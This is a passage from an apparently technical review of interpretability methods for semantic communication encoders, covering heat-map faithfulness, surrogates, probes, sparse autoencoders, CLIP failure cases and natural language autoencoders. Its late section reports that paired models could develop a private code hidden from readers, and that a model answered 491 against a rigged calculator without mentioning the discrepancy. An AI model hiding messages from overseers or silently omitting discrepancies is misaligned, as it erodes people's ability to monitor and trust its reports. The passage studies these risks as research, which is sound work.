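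When a receiver has several tasks, the sender also has to weight them. *SemHARQ* (2024) multiplies a feature's gradient score for each task by that task's weight and adds up the results. Suppose vehicle detection has a weight of 0.9 and detecting wheelchair users has a weight of 0.1. A feature that scores 0.2 for vehicles and 0 for wheelchairs gets a total of 0.18. A feature that scores 1 for wheelchairs and 0 for vehicles gets 0.1, so the sender would drop it first. The published task weights would be enough to explain this error.

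*Importance-aware Resource Allocation for Collaborative Task-Oriented Semantic Communication* (Lei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses Integrated Gradients to decide how many bits each latent number gets. The scores are computed once, before the system goes into use, so the sender only has to look them up. If such scores are averages over many pictures, they could hide features that matter in only a few. For example, a number that changes the receiver's confidence by 30 points in 1% of pictures, and not at all in the rest, averages 0.3 points. It would get fewer bits than a number that changes confidence by one point in every picture, even though the unusual pictures depend on it. Lei and colleagues tested the system on small pictures of objects, animals and clothes, so their results cannot show whether this would harm particular groups of people.

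### A system designed to explain itself

Several of LAM-SC's designers returned to interpretability in 2026. Jiang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Task-Oriented Token Communication for AI-Native 6G Networks*, propose ET-TokenCom, which sends a driving scene and produces a heat map at the receiver. It works in five steps:

1. A visual encoder turns the picture into visual tokens that preserve edges, textures and positions.
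2. CLIP, the large model that matches pictures with text, processes the same picture and produces "task tokens", which should indicate what matters for the task. A learned layer converts them to a format compatible with the visual tokens.
3. An attention module uses the task tokens as queries and the visual tokens as keys and values. It strengthens the visual tokens with high attention weights and weakens the others.
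4. The sender compresses the result and transmits it over a simulated noisy channel.
5. The decoder turns the received tokens into a heat map of the scene.

In this design, CLIP receives only the image, with no written instruction such as "look for hazards". The system learns about the task from its training data, which record where drivers looked in traffic videos. The decoder is trained to produce a map that matches the drivers' gaze and to reconstruct features accurately.

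Jiang, Mao and colleagues first compared maps from versions of their system with and without task tokens. Without the tokens, the maps mostly highlighted the road ahead. The full system's maps also highlighted nearby traffic signs and possible hazards, and looked closer to the drivers' gaze. This comparison is based on example pictures, not a count of hazards found.

They then added channel noise and compared the system with two models that predict drivers' gaze. They scored each with SIM, which usually measures the overlap between two maps after each is scaled to a total of 1. If drivers spend 70% of their time looking at the left half of a scene and 30% at the right, a map that weights both halves equally scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, the sum of the smaller share in each half. ET-TokenCom had the highest SIM at every noise level.

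Neither experiment tested whether the maps are faithful, meaning whether they identify what the model used. SIM measures a map's agreement with people, so if drivers usually overlook cyclists at a junction, a high-scoring map would not highlight the cyclists, whether or not the encoder's tokens contain them. The map was also the only output tested, so there was no separate decision, such as when to brake, for it to explain.

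Jiang, Mao and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that heat maps are limited in how well they can measure a token's necessity to the final decision, and they propose hiding or replacing tokens in future work. Such a test would be fairly simple. An engineer could remove the tokens for a highlighted cyclist, then the same number of tokens from a dark area, and compare how much each change affects the output.

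### Fuzzy rules and other simple substitutes

A surrogate, such as a set of fuzzy rules, is a simple model that people can study in place of the complicated one it imitates. In *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) built such rules from the latent vectors of vision transformers that process images of the digestive tract. They did not study transmission, but a semantic encoder could use the same kind of transformer.

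The method groups similar vectors for patches of normal and abnormal tissue and uses the centre of each group as a prototype. It then rates a new patch's similarity to each prototype from 0 to 1 and describes the rating as Low, Medium or High. These categories overlap. For example, if they are centred on 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a similarity of 0.8 is 25% Medium and 75% High.

With one prototype for each kind of tissue, a rule might be:

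IF similarity to abnormal tissue is High AND similarity to normal tissue is Low, THEN the patch is abnormal.

The method multiplies a patch's similarity to each prototype by how well that prototype fits its main label. Suppose the fit is 0.75 for both prototypes, and a patch has a similarity of 0.8 to abnormal tissue and 0.2 to normal tissue. The evidence is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 for abnormal and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 for normal. The difference of 0.45 favours "abnormal". A doctor can check the reasoning by looking at real patches that resemble each prototype.

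When the transformer had been trained on endoscopy images, the fuzzy classifier was nearly as accurate as two standard classifiers that used the same vectors. This shows that the vectors contain enough information for simple rules to work well. The rules always agree with the fuzzy classifier because both use the same evidence, but this agreement doesn't establish that the transformer or the other classifiers distinguish tissue in the same way.

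An engineer could try to describe LAM-SC's attention network with a rule such as "IF a segment is small AND its contrast is low, THEN drop it". The usual test of such a rule is fidelity, the share of inputs for which the rule and the network make the same decision. Suppose the network keeps 950 of 1,000 segments and drops 50, and the rule matches 940 of the keeps and 20 of the drops. Its fidelity is 96%, but it misses 60% of the dropped segments. A rule that kept every segment would have a fidelity of 95%. Engineers interested in errors should therefore measure agreement separately for the segments that the network dropped.

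### Testing whether a heat map is faithful

The most common test of a heat map's faithfulness is deletion. A program removes pixels or patches from a picture, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, which gives a small area under the confidence curve. An insertion test starts with an empty picture and adds the highest-ranked parts first, so a larger area is better.

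Comparing a heat map's deletion score with the score for random deletion shows whether the map does better than chance. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) made this comparison for models that inspect semiconductor wafers. Lower scores are better, so the heat map for one convolutional network, at 0.544, did worse than random deletion, at 0.508. For a small vision transformer, attention rollout did better than random deletion, scoring 0.221 against 0.480.

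The result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Suppose f = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output by 5, and setting x₁ to zero changes it by 3, so x₂ seems more important. If the test instead adds the same amount of noise to either input, x₁ has three times the effect. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result for linear models in *Back to the Baseline*. They also tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and found that the methods' ranking changed substantially with the replacement.

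Rankings by insertion were more stable, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from pictures very unlike real ones. This is a particular concern for semantic decoders, which may fill a blank area with plausible content instead of treating it as missing.

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). An engineer who tries several methods and reports the most sensible-looking map could easily choose one that confirms what they already believed.

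Another check replaces the model's learned weights with random ones. A faithful heat map should change, because this removes everything the model learned about cyclists. Picard and colleagues describe earlier studies in which some methods produced maps that depended only on the picture, so a map might outline a cyclist neatly just because the cyclist has clear edges. Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong things.

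Researchers also dispute whether attention explains a model's output at all. Sceptics have two good arguments based on the attention formula. If two patches have the same value vector v, moving attention from one to the other changes the map but not the output. A patch with a large weight also contributes little if its value vector is close to zero. In addition, a token can receive high attention for reasons unrelated to its meaning. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes parts of language models that keep attending to a "sink", a position that receives attention whatever it contains.

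Still, attention does determine how information moves between tokens, and rollout did far better than chance on the wafer images. Recent comparisons suggest that rollout is informative but not the best method. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed patches from pictures in order of importance and then in the opposite order, and measured faithfulness as the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, rollout scored 0.27, the lowest of four methods, and the best scored 0.38. The gap was wider on a second dataset, where rollout scored 0.15 and the best method 0.46.

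*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tested eight explanation methods on models that answer questions about pictures. For correct answers on one benchmark, rollout had an insertion score of 0.541 and the best method, VTRACE, had 0.603. VTRACE scored almost as high for wrong answers, at 0.591, which is encouraging for engineers, who mostly need explanations of mistakes. But the tests did not involve compression or a noisy link, and a faithful map of the pixels behind a wrong answer doesn't explain why the model got the answer wrong.

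### Content that was never sent

A heat map at the receiver can score only the data that arrived. In methods such as Integrated Gradients, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output for the actual input x and the output for a baseline x′. They therefore leave out anything the decoder would have produced from the baseline.

Suppose the sender omits the colour of a woman's purple bag and the decoder draws it black. If the decoder gives black a probability of 60% for both this transmission and a blank one, the scores for "black" add up to 0. This suggests that the colour came from the decoder, although positive and negative scores could also have cancelled out. Many heat maps don't show this total because the software rescales the scores. Im and colleagues, for example, scale their patch scores to add up to 1. A map scaled this way always has a brightest area, even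 if nothing in the transmission affected the colour.

Their system does give the receiver a more direct record of which patches are missing. Along with the picture data, the sender transmits one bit for each of the 196 patches to show whether it was selected. This adds less than 0.004 bits per pixel. The server replaces each missing patch with a learned "surrogate token", so that its classifier doesn't use a rough guess as evidence. The record doesn't show whether a missing patch contained a cyclist or empty pavement.

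The absence of content can also affect the output. If the encoder drops a cyclist and the receiver reports a clear road, a heat map will probably highlight the road. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) showed that image classifiers often use the absence of a feature as evidence, and that standard attribution doesn't reveal this. For example, a network may recognise one breed of dog partly because the picture lacks another breed's snout.

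Their remedy is to calculate scores for the same output on other pictures. An engineer could take scenes with cyclists and calculate attribution scores for the output "clear road". Strongly negative scores on the cyclists would indicate that the receiver relies on their absence. This could show that dropping a cyclist is dangerous, but the engineer would still have to compare the transmission with the original to find out whether the sender dropped one from a particular scene.

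### From single pictures to groups

A single heat map can suggest a bias if it highlights something that should not matter. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of skin lesions in which colourful patches appeared with every benign lesion but no malignant ones. The heat maps showed that the classifier was using the patches. When the researchers retrained it with a penalty for relying on them, the share of attribution inside the patches fell from 0.40 to 0.08.

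The new maps looked much better, but the classifier was still biased. When Hesse and colleagues put patches beside malignant lesions instead, it identified only 17% of those lesions correctly. It had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Ordinary heat maps could not show this, but comparing accuracy with and without patches revealed the bias. Penalising the reliance on missing patches as well raised accuracy on these lesions to 43%.

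Other biases don't show up in any single map. If an encoder drops wheelchair users more often than other pedestrians, the map for one missing wheelchair user may look the same as the map for another missing pedestrian. Averaging the maps for each group might help explain the difference in how often they are dropped, but positive and negative scores can cancel out.

Surrogates are better suited to studying groups because they summarise many cases. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, asked three older language models to estimate kidney function for 20,000 simulated patients. They varied age, sex, race and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product the kidneys remove, and fitted a regression to the answers. In the regression, being Black multiplied the estimate by a fixed factor.

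| Source of the estimate | Factor for Black patients |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |
| Medical equation from 2009, since rejected | 1.159 |

GPT-4 therefore estimated kidney function about 15% higher for a Black patient than for a White patient with the same age, sex and creatinine level. The higher estimate could make a Black patient's kidney disease look less serious than it is. GPT-4's factor is close to the one in the rejected equation, which suggests, but does not prove, that the model learned the adjustment from medical texts.

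The surrogate's average estimate was 111.0, compared with 111.7 for GPT-4. The two could still disagree on individual patients, and GPT-4's answers clustered around certain values while the surrogate's varied smoothly. Han and colleagues also had to suspect in advance that race mattered and include it in the regression. An engineer could study a semantic encoder the same way, by varying the people in simulated scenes and recording whom it leaves out, but the regression would not show how the encoder represents those people internally.

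## Can the encoder's internal vectors be translated into concepts?

An engineer can check whether an encoder detected a cyclist by examining its latent vectors. Reading the numbers in a vector one at a time seldom works, because each number usually mixes several concepts. Engineers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers.

### Testing for one concept

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a latent vector x and calculates a score:

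score = w · x + b

The engineer collects vectors from pictures with and without cyclists, and a program adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the score separates the two groups. The encoder doesn't change. In the rotated code described earlier, a cyclist was (0.71, 0.71) by day and (0, 1.41) at night. A probe with w = (0.71, 0.71) and b = 0 gives both scenes a score of 1 and both empty streets a score of 0, although neither number in the vector is enough on its own to identify the cyclist.

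A probe can help locate a fault. If it detects the cyclist in the encoder's output and the received picture has no cyclist, the cyclist was probably lost after encoding. A negative result is weaker evidence, because superposition can hide a concept from a linear test. The engineer also has to think of cyclists in advance and label examples of them. *LatentQA* notes that probes usually output only a number or a single token.

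Positive results need a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper cites similar results for AI, where probes, heat maps and sparse autoencoders have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

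This is not very surprising for probes, because an untrained network can pass on much of the information in a picture, and the probe may learn to extract the concept from it during its own training. An engineer who only wants to know where the cyclist disappeared may not care whether the encoder learned to preserve cyclists or did so by accident. To explain what the encoder learned, though, the engineer should train the same probe on a copy of the encoder with random weights and count only the improvement over that copy.

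### Finding many concepts at once

A sparse autoencoder looks for thousands of directions without any labels. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, give the standard equations:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_decᵀ z + b_dec

Here x is a latent vector from the large model, and z is usually a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Each entry is the activation of one feature, and each row of the matrix W_dec is that feature's direction. The function σ sets most activations to zero, so x̂ approximates x as a sum of a few directions. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets b to minimise the average of

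‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many features, and S is commonly the sum of the activations. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The earlier example with three concepts in two dimensions shows why this can separate mixed concepts. "Snow" was an arrow of length 1 pointing to 4 o'clock, or (0.87, −0.5). A dictionary with one arrow pointing right and another pointing down can reproduce it exactly with activations of 0.87 and 0.5, which add up to 1.37. A dictionary with an arrow at 4 o'clock needs only a single activation of 1, so it has a lower penalty and training favours it.

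The penalty also makes activations too small. For a vector of length 1 along a feature's own direction, an activation of a gives a loss of (1 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the activation would be 0.9 instead of 1. Many recent autoencoders avoid this by using the top-k rule, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero.

A dictionary cannot recover a concept that the vector does not encode. In the same example, a scene with all three concepts and a scene with none both produced (0, 0), so a sparse autoencoder would assign both scenes the same concepts.

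A sparse autoencoder can also miss concepts that are present in the encoder's vectors. In a 2024 forum comment, Bushnaq estimated that replacing a language model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Newer autoencoders may do better, but an engineer who finds no cyclist among the active features should still check the remainder, x − x̂, before concluding that the encoder missed the cyclist.

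### Naming a feature and switching it off

Training gives each feature a direction but no name. To name a feature, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, automated this for CLIP. They averaged the embeddings of a feature's most activating pictures to get x̄, and compared the average with the embedding t of each candidate label:

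s(t) = cos(x̄, t) − cos(x̄, t_empty)

The feature gets the label with the highest score. The second term, the similarity to an empty text, is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect which label is chosen. It shows whether the chosen label fits better than no label. For language models, which can have millions of features, the pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses another language model to describe each feature, then scores the descriptions.

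A name describes when a feature is active, not what it does. To test its effect, researchers set its activation to zero, rebuild the vector and compare the outputs. CLIP's output y is the cosine similarity between an image and a text, so the importance of feature j, with activation aⱼ, is

Rⱼ = y − y(with aⱼ = 0) ≈ aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ

The approximation is useful because one calculation covers every active feature.

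Suppose an image's embedding has 3 units of "bird" and 4 units of "branch", at right angles to each other, and the text's embedding points along "bird". The similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. Switching off "bird" lowers it to 0, so the importance of "bird" is 0.6. Switching off "branch" raises it to 1, so the importance of "branch" is −0.4. The approximate values are 0.38 and −0.38, which have the right signs but understate the effect of "bird". An older technique, the Logit Lens, only compares each feature's direction with the text, so it would give "branch" a score of 0 and miss its effect.

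Dreyer and colleagues checked their scores with a deletion test on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, deleting features instead of pixels. The area under the curve was about 17 when they deleted features in order of estimated importance and just over 25 when they deleted them in random order, so the scores helped identify which features CLIP used in its final layer.

### Unexpected cues in CLIP

CLIP is especially relevant because communication systems such as ET-TokenCom already use it. The study by Dreyer and colleagues comes closest to inspecting the inside of a semantic encoder for faults, although they didn't compress or transmit anything.

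Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 30,000 features, of which 64 could be active at once, on vectors from CLIP's last layer. In one of the larger versions of CLIP, 17,455 features were active often enough to study. Most were hard to interpret because the pictures that activated them did not look much alike. Features with stronger activations tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.75. Even so, the features matched 5,363 different labels, compared with fewer than 500 for principal components. Some represented things outside the expected list of object names, such as "clipart", "game rendering" and "US states".

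To find faults, Dreyer and colleagues first measured how much each feature normally contributed to CLIP's score for a class, using training pictures of that class. They then examined pictures of other things that CLIP matched to the class with high confidence. For each feature, they calculated

z = (R − μ) / σ

where R is its contribution in the new picture, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its normal contributions. They flagged features with a z above 3 and inspected them by hand. For example, a feature for building machinery might contribute 0.01 on average to the match between real birds and the word "crane", with a standard deviation of 0.02. If it contributed 0.15 in a new picture, z would be 7.

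The search turned up more than 220 failure cases, which fell into four groups:

- words with several meanings, such as "crane"
- compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat"
- writing that appeared in the picture
- visual cues that often accompany an object without being part of it

Larger versions of CLIP were more robust. Starting the text with a phrase such as "an image of" helped when the picture contained writing, but helped less when a word had several meanings.

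These faults could easily cause semantic errors. A receiver that chose the label closest to a transmitted CLIP vector might report a bird when the image shows a building site, even if every number arrived intact. The flagged features would show which cue caused the error.

Manual inspection was necessary because the dead salmon problem also applies here. If contributions follow a normal distribution, a feature's contribution exceeds a z-score of 3 by chance 0.135% of the time. With 64 active features per picture, that would produce about 86 false alarms per 1,000 pictures.

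The strongest evidence comes from a medical version of CLIP. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its image embeddings to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin lesions. Two of the most influential features represented red or pink colouring in the background, which the classifier treated as a sign that the lesion was not melanoma. They tested this by changing the amount of red in the pictures:

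| Pictures | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy with altered red colouring |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Other lesions | 68.1% | 82.8% |

They then trained a second classifier, adding random amounts of the red feature's direction to the embeddings so that redness was no longer a reliable clue. Adding red to the pictures then lowered accuracy on melanoma by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6. They didn't have to retrain CLIP, so an operator who can only download a model's weights could do the same.

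This experiment covers all three tasks. The list of influential features drew attention to the problem, the colour test confirmed it, and the successful repair indicated that the fault lay in how the classifier used redness, not in CLIP's recording of it. An engineer could have run the colour test without looking inside the model, but would have had to suspect red backgrounds first. Qiu and colleagues' tests on faces had the same limitation.

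Dreyer and colleagues examined only CLIP's final layer and used a smaller CLIP model to name the features, which may share some of the same confusions. Their method looks for cues that contribute too much and wasn't designed to find content that an encoder leaves out, which is often the more serious problem in communication.

### Messages between AI agents

Some AI agents send each other latent vectors instead of text. A sparse autoencoder can both analyse and compress these messages. Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, tried this on messages between two vision-language models, Qwen3.5-9B and LFM2.5-VL-1.6B. The models communicated through Vision Wormhole, a system that translates one model's visual features into a form that a different model can use.

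Every message has 1,026 positions with 512 numbers each. At four bytes per number, that is 2,052 KB, however simple the content. Wu and Zhu trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on these messages, leaving both models unchanged. For each active feature, the sender would transmit two bytes to identify it and two for its activation. With four active features per position, a message takes

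1,026 × 4 × (2 + 2) = 16,416 bytes, or 16 KB

This is 128 times smaller than the original. The table shows the effect on seven sets of reasoning, knowledge and programming questions. The reconstruction error is the length of the difference between the original message and the rebuilt one, divided by the length of the original.

| Active features per position | Message size | Reconstruction error | Average accuracy |
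|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 2,052 KB | 0 | 49.85% |
| 32 | 128.3 KB | 0.0088 | 50.40% |
| 16 | 64.1 KB | 0.0098 | 48.99% |
| 8 | 32.1 KB | 0.0098 | 48.27% |
| 4 | 16.0 KB | 0.0116 | 49.77% |

Average accuracy barely changed, but scores on individual tests changed more. With four features per position, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 36.0% on one programming test and rose from 75.5% to 79.0% on a set of easy science questions. Wu and Zhu ran each test only once, so either change could be due to chance.

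Most of the saving probably doesn't come from sparse coding. The system's documentation indicates that the meaningful content is concentrated in 18 of the 1,026 positions. Sending only those 18, at two bytes per number, would take 18 KB, almost the same as the sparse code. Wu and Zhu point this out, but they did not test whether a receiver could rebuild the other positions.

The low reconstruction error could be misleading for the same reason, since it is an average over all positions. If the 18 important positions contain numbers of typical size and all the error falls on them, their error would be √(1,026/18) × 0.0116, or about 9%.

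Wu and Zhu also switched off all the features at one of the 18 positions, which carries information about style. The squared error of the whole message rose 28-fold, while the error at the positions that carry meaning did not change. The autoencoder processes each position independently, so a change at one position could not have affected the others, and this result is not evidence that style and meaning are separate. When they replaced the tokens that carry meaning with those from another message, the reconstruction followed the other message. They measured only the reconstruction in these tests, so it is unknown how the receiving model would have responded.

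The autoencoder used only 50 of its 4,096 features, and the sets it used for different tasks were very similar. This could mean that the messages share a small vocabulary, but Wu and Zhu note that repeated positions or a failure in training could produce the same pattern. An engineer would need to name the 50 features and test their effect on the receiver before treating them as the concepts in a message.

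### The price of unmixed features

A dictionary is easiest to read when each feature stands for one concept, but such a dictionary may be less efficient. Mencattini and colleagues describe the conflict with three quantities:

- R, the rate, is the average number of active features, E‖z‖₀.
- D, the distortion, is the average squared error, E‖x − x̂‖².
- P, the polysemanticity, is the average over all features of 1 − max cos²(feature, concept), where the maximum is over the true concepts.

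A feature that points exactly along one concept adds nothing to P. For one halfway between two perpendicular concepts, cos² is ½ for each, so it contributes ½ to the average. The trade-off is then a function that gives the lowest possible rate within limits on the other two:

R*(D₀, P₀) = the smallest R for which D ≤ D₀ and P ≤ P₀

Mencattini and colleagues prove that lowering P₀ can never reduce R*. A stricter limit on mixing rules out some autoencoders and adds no new ones, so the best remaining one cannot be better than before. Their conclusion that unmixed features are "never a free lunch" is stronger than what they prove. The best autoencoder may already be unmixed, and requiring unmixed features then does not raise R*, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.

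To calculate the cost, they make several simplifying assumptions. Each concept is either present or absent, the concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, and each feature adds whole concepts to the reconstruction. An unmixed dictionary that never adds absent concepts then has a simple property. Each concept in a scene either activates one feature, which adds 1 to the rate, or goes missing, which adds 1 to the squared error. Averaged over all scenes, this gives

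D + R = E‖c‖₀

where c is a list of ones and zeros showing which concepts are present, and ‖c‖₀ is the number of ones.

Suppose there are four concepts (cyclist, helmet, snow and shop sign), each present in half of all scenes, so that a scene contains 2 of them on average. A dictionary with three of the concepts has a rate of 3 × ½ = 1.5 and a distortion of ½. The table compares this dictionary with others, including some with a mixed feature that activates only when a cyclist and a helmet are both present.

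| Features in the dictionary | R | D | R + D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate concepts | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Three separate concepts | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| All four separate concepts | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Snow, sign and "cyclist with helmet", if all concepts occur independently | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Snow, sign and "cyclist with helmet", if cyclists and helmets always occur together | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

When there is room for only three features, mixing is better in both cases. If the concepts are independent, mixing gives the same distortion as keeping three separate concepts, but at a lower rate. If cyclists and helmets always occur together, mixing eliminates the distortion. Mencattini and colleagues emphasise the importance of how often concepts occur together, rather than whether they are correlated. In a simulation with 20 concepts in six dimensions, stricter limits on mixing also raised the rate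 or the distortion.

Explanations could be less reliable for unusual people or objects if an autoencoder merges concepts that usually appear together. For example, if 95% of cyclists in the training pictures wore helmets, the autoencoder might learn a single feature for cyclists and helmets. It could then describe a cyclist without a helmet incorrectly, even if the encoder's vector represented that person accurately.

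The trade-off matters for a radio link only if the link carries the sparse code itself. If the sender transmits the encoder's original vector and engineers use the autoencoder only to inspect it, unmixed features require no extra bandwidth. In Wu and Zhu's format, each active feature takes 32 bits, so sparse codes averaging 1.5 and 1.25 active features would average 48 and 40 bits.

Even then, R counts features, not bits. A sender could report the four concepts in the example as four yes-or-no answers, which take four bits whether a scene contains all of them or none. If cyclists and helmets always occurred together, one answer would determine the other, and a good compression program would use only three bits. The separate features would then take no more bits than the mixed one. D also measures error in a latent vector, and that error may differ considerably from the loss of meaning in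 the received picture. The theory does not include noise on the link.

### Are the features real?

A sparse autoencoder trained twice on the same vectors may find different features. In the example with four independent concepts and three unmixed features, omitting any one of the four gives the same rate and distortion. Training therefore does not favour any one choice, and random starting values could determine whether the dictionary contains "cyclist". An engineer who saw only a dictionary without it might wrongly conclude that the encoder does not represent cyclists. Méloux and colleagues regard this kind of ambiguity as a major reason that interpretability findings vary so much and generalise poorly. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, reporting its uncertainty and testing it against alternatives.

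It is also hard to measure whether a feature stands for a single concept. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine common metrics on sparse autoencoders for Gemma, a family of open language models. They compared pairs in which one autoencoder used no more features and made no larger errors than the other. By their theory, the more efficient autoencoder's features should mix concepts more. AutoInterp, an expensive metric based on a language model's judgement of the features, rated them as less mixed in 89% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On autoencoders with the top-k rule, only two of the nine metrics did better than chance, and only slightly.

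This is weaker evidence against AutoInterp than it seems. The theorem concerns the best possible autoencoder within each set of limits. A real autoencoder can be both less efficient and more mixed than another because its training went badly, so even a perfect metric could conflict with the prediction for many pairs of autoencoders. The comparison still shows that the metrics give conflicting results, so an engineer shouldn't rely on any single one.

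Some researchers doubt that a separate dictionary is necessary. As described earlier, Arora and colleagues found neurons in language models about as useful as sparse features for describing a computation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) goes further and argues that most neurons in modern networks are understandable without untangling. Hardly any neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that flaws in the architecture and weak tools caused the earlier confusion.

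*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises related evidence from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works. When Goodfire's researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in certain layers of a language model, the loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that the model's output depends mostly on a few neurons for any given input.

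If this holds for semantic encoders, engineers could study their neurons directly and avoid the errors that a second network introduces. But the transmitted vector is often the direct output of a matrix multiplication, so a sparse autoencoder or a probe could still be useful for interpreting it.

### Turning vectors into sentences

A list of features can be hard to interpret even if every feature is named correctly. "Cyclist", "red" and "left" might describe a red bicycle on the left or a cyclist turning left at a red light. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe latent vectors in sentences. LatentQA trains a model on activations paired with questions and answers about them, so an engineer can ask open-ended questions. The training examples need known answers and may not cover unexpected information that an encoder uses.

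*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no answers about the activations. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The method starts with two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a written explanation. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild h from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h. The arrangement resembles a semantic communication system whose message is ordinary text.

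They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average. Initial training of the two copies on summaries of the text that produced each activation brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Because 20% to 40% of the variance is still unexplained, an explanation that doesn't mention a cyclist is poor evidence that the activation contains no information about one.

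In Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an explanation counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, even if the text is false or unreadable. The two copies could therefore, in principle, develop a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, reordered their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

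The explanations contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more often correct than names, quotations and other details. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. On average, removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this did not hold consistently enough to identify individual errors reliably. These weaknesses are a problem for engineers studying a semantic encoder, who often need to know whether one number, name or object was preserved.

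The method has nonetheless helped to explain some real faults. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. That language appeared in the explanations well before the model used it, and often before the prompt contained any plausible clue to it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. An operator who uses another company's model could notice such a fault from its answers, but seldom has the training data needed to confirm the cause.

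In another case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had already computed the answer and used its own result, and a separate analysis of the model's features supported this. The model's answer was correct, but a semantic decoder that behaved this way could replace a correct, surprising number with the one it had predicted.

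Editing an explanation can test whether it describes something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the explanation of its activation mentioned rabbits, carrots and habits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed these to mice, cheese and houses, reconstructed activations from the original and edited explanations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When this addition was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The intervention succeeded only about half the time and some of the lines were odd, but it is still better evidence than a plausible explanation alone.

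These methods would be difficult to transfer to many semantic encoders. Natural language autoencoders need access to a model's activations, so they cannot be used on a model available only through prompts. They also start from copies of the language model under study, so they cannot be built directly from an image encoder such as CLIP, which cannot write sentences. An engineer would have to train a language model to read CLIP's vectors, and no published test shows how accurate its descriptions would be.

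Simpler translations use one matrix per layer to turn an activation into a list of words. The Jacobian lens builds this matrix by averaging gradients over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, largely discards the groups that give poor results and filters out spurious words. It recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but they describe the work as preliminary.

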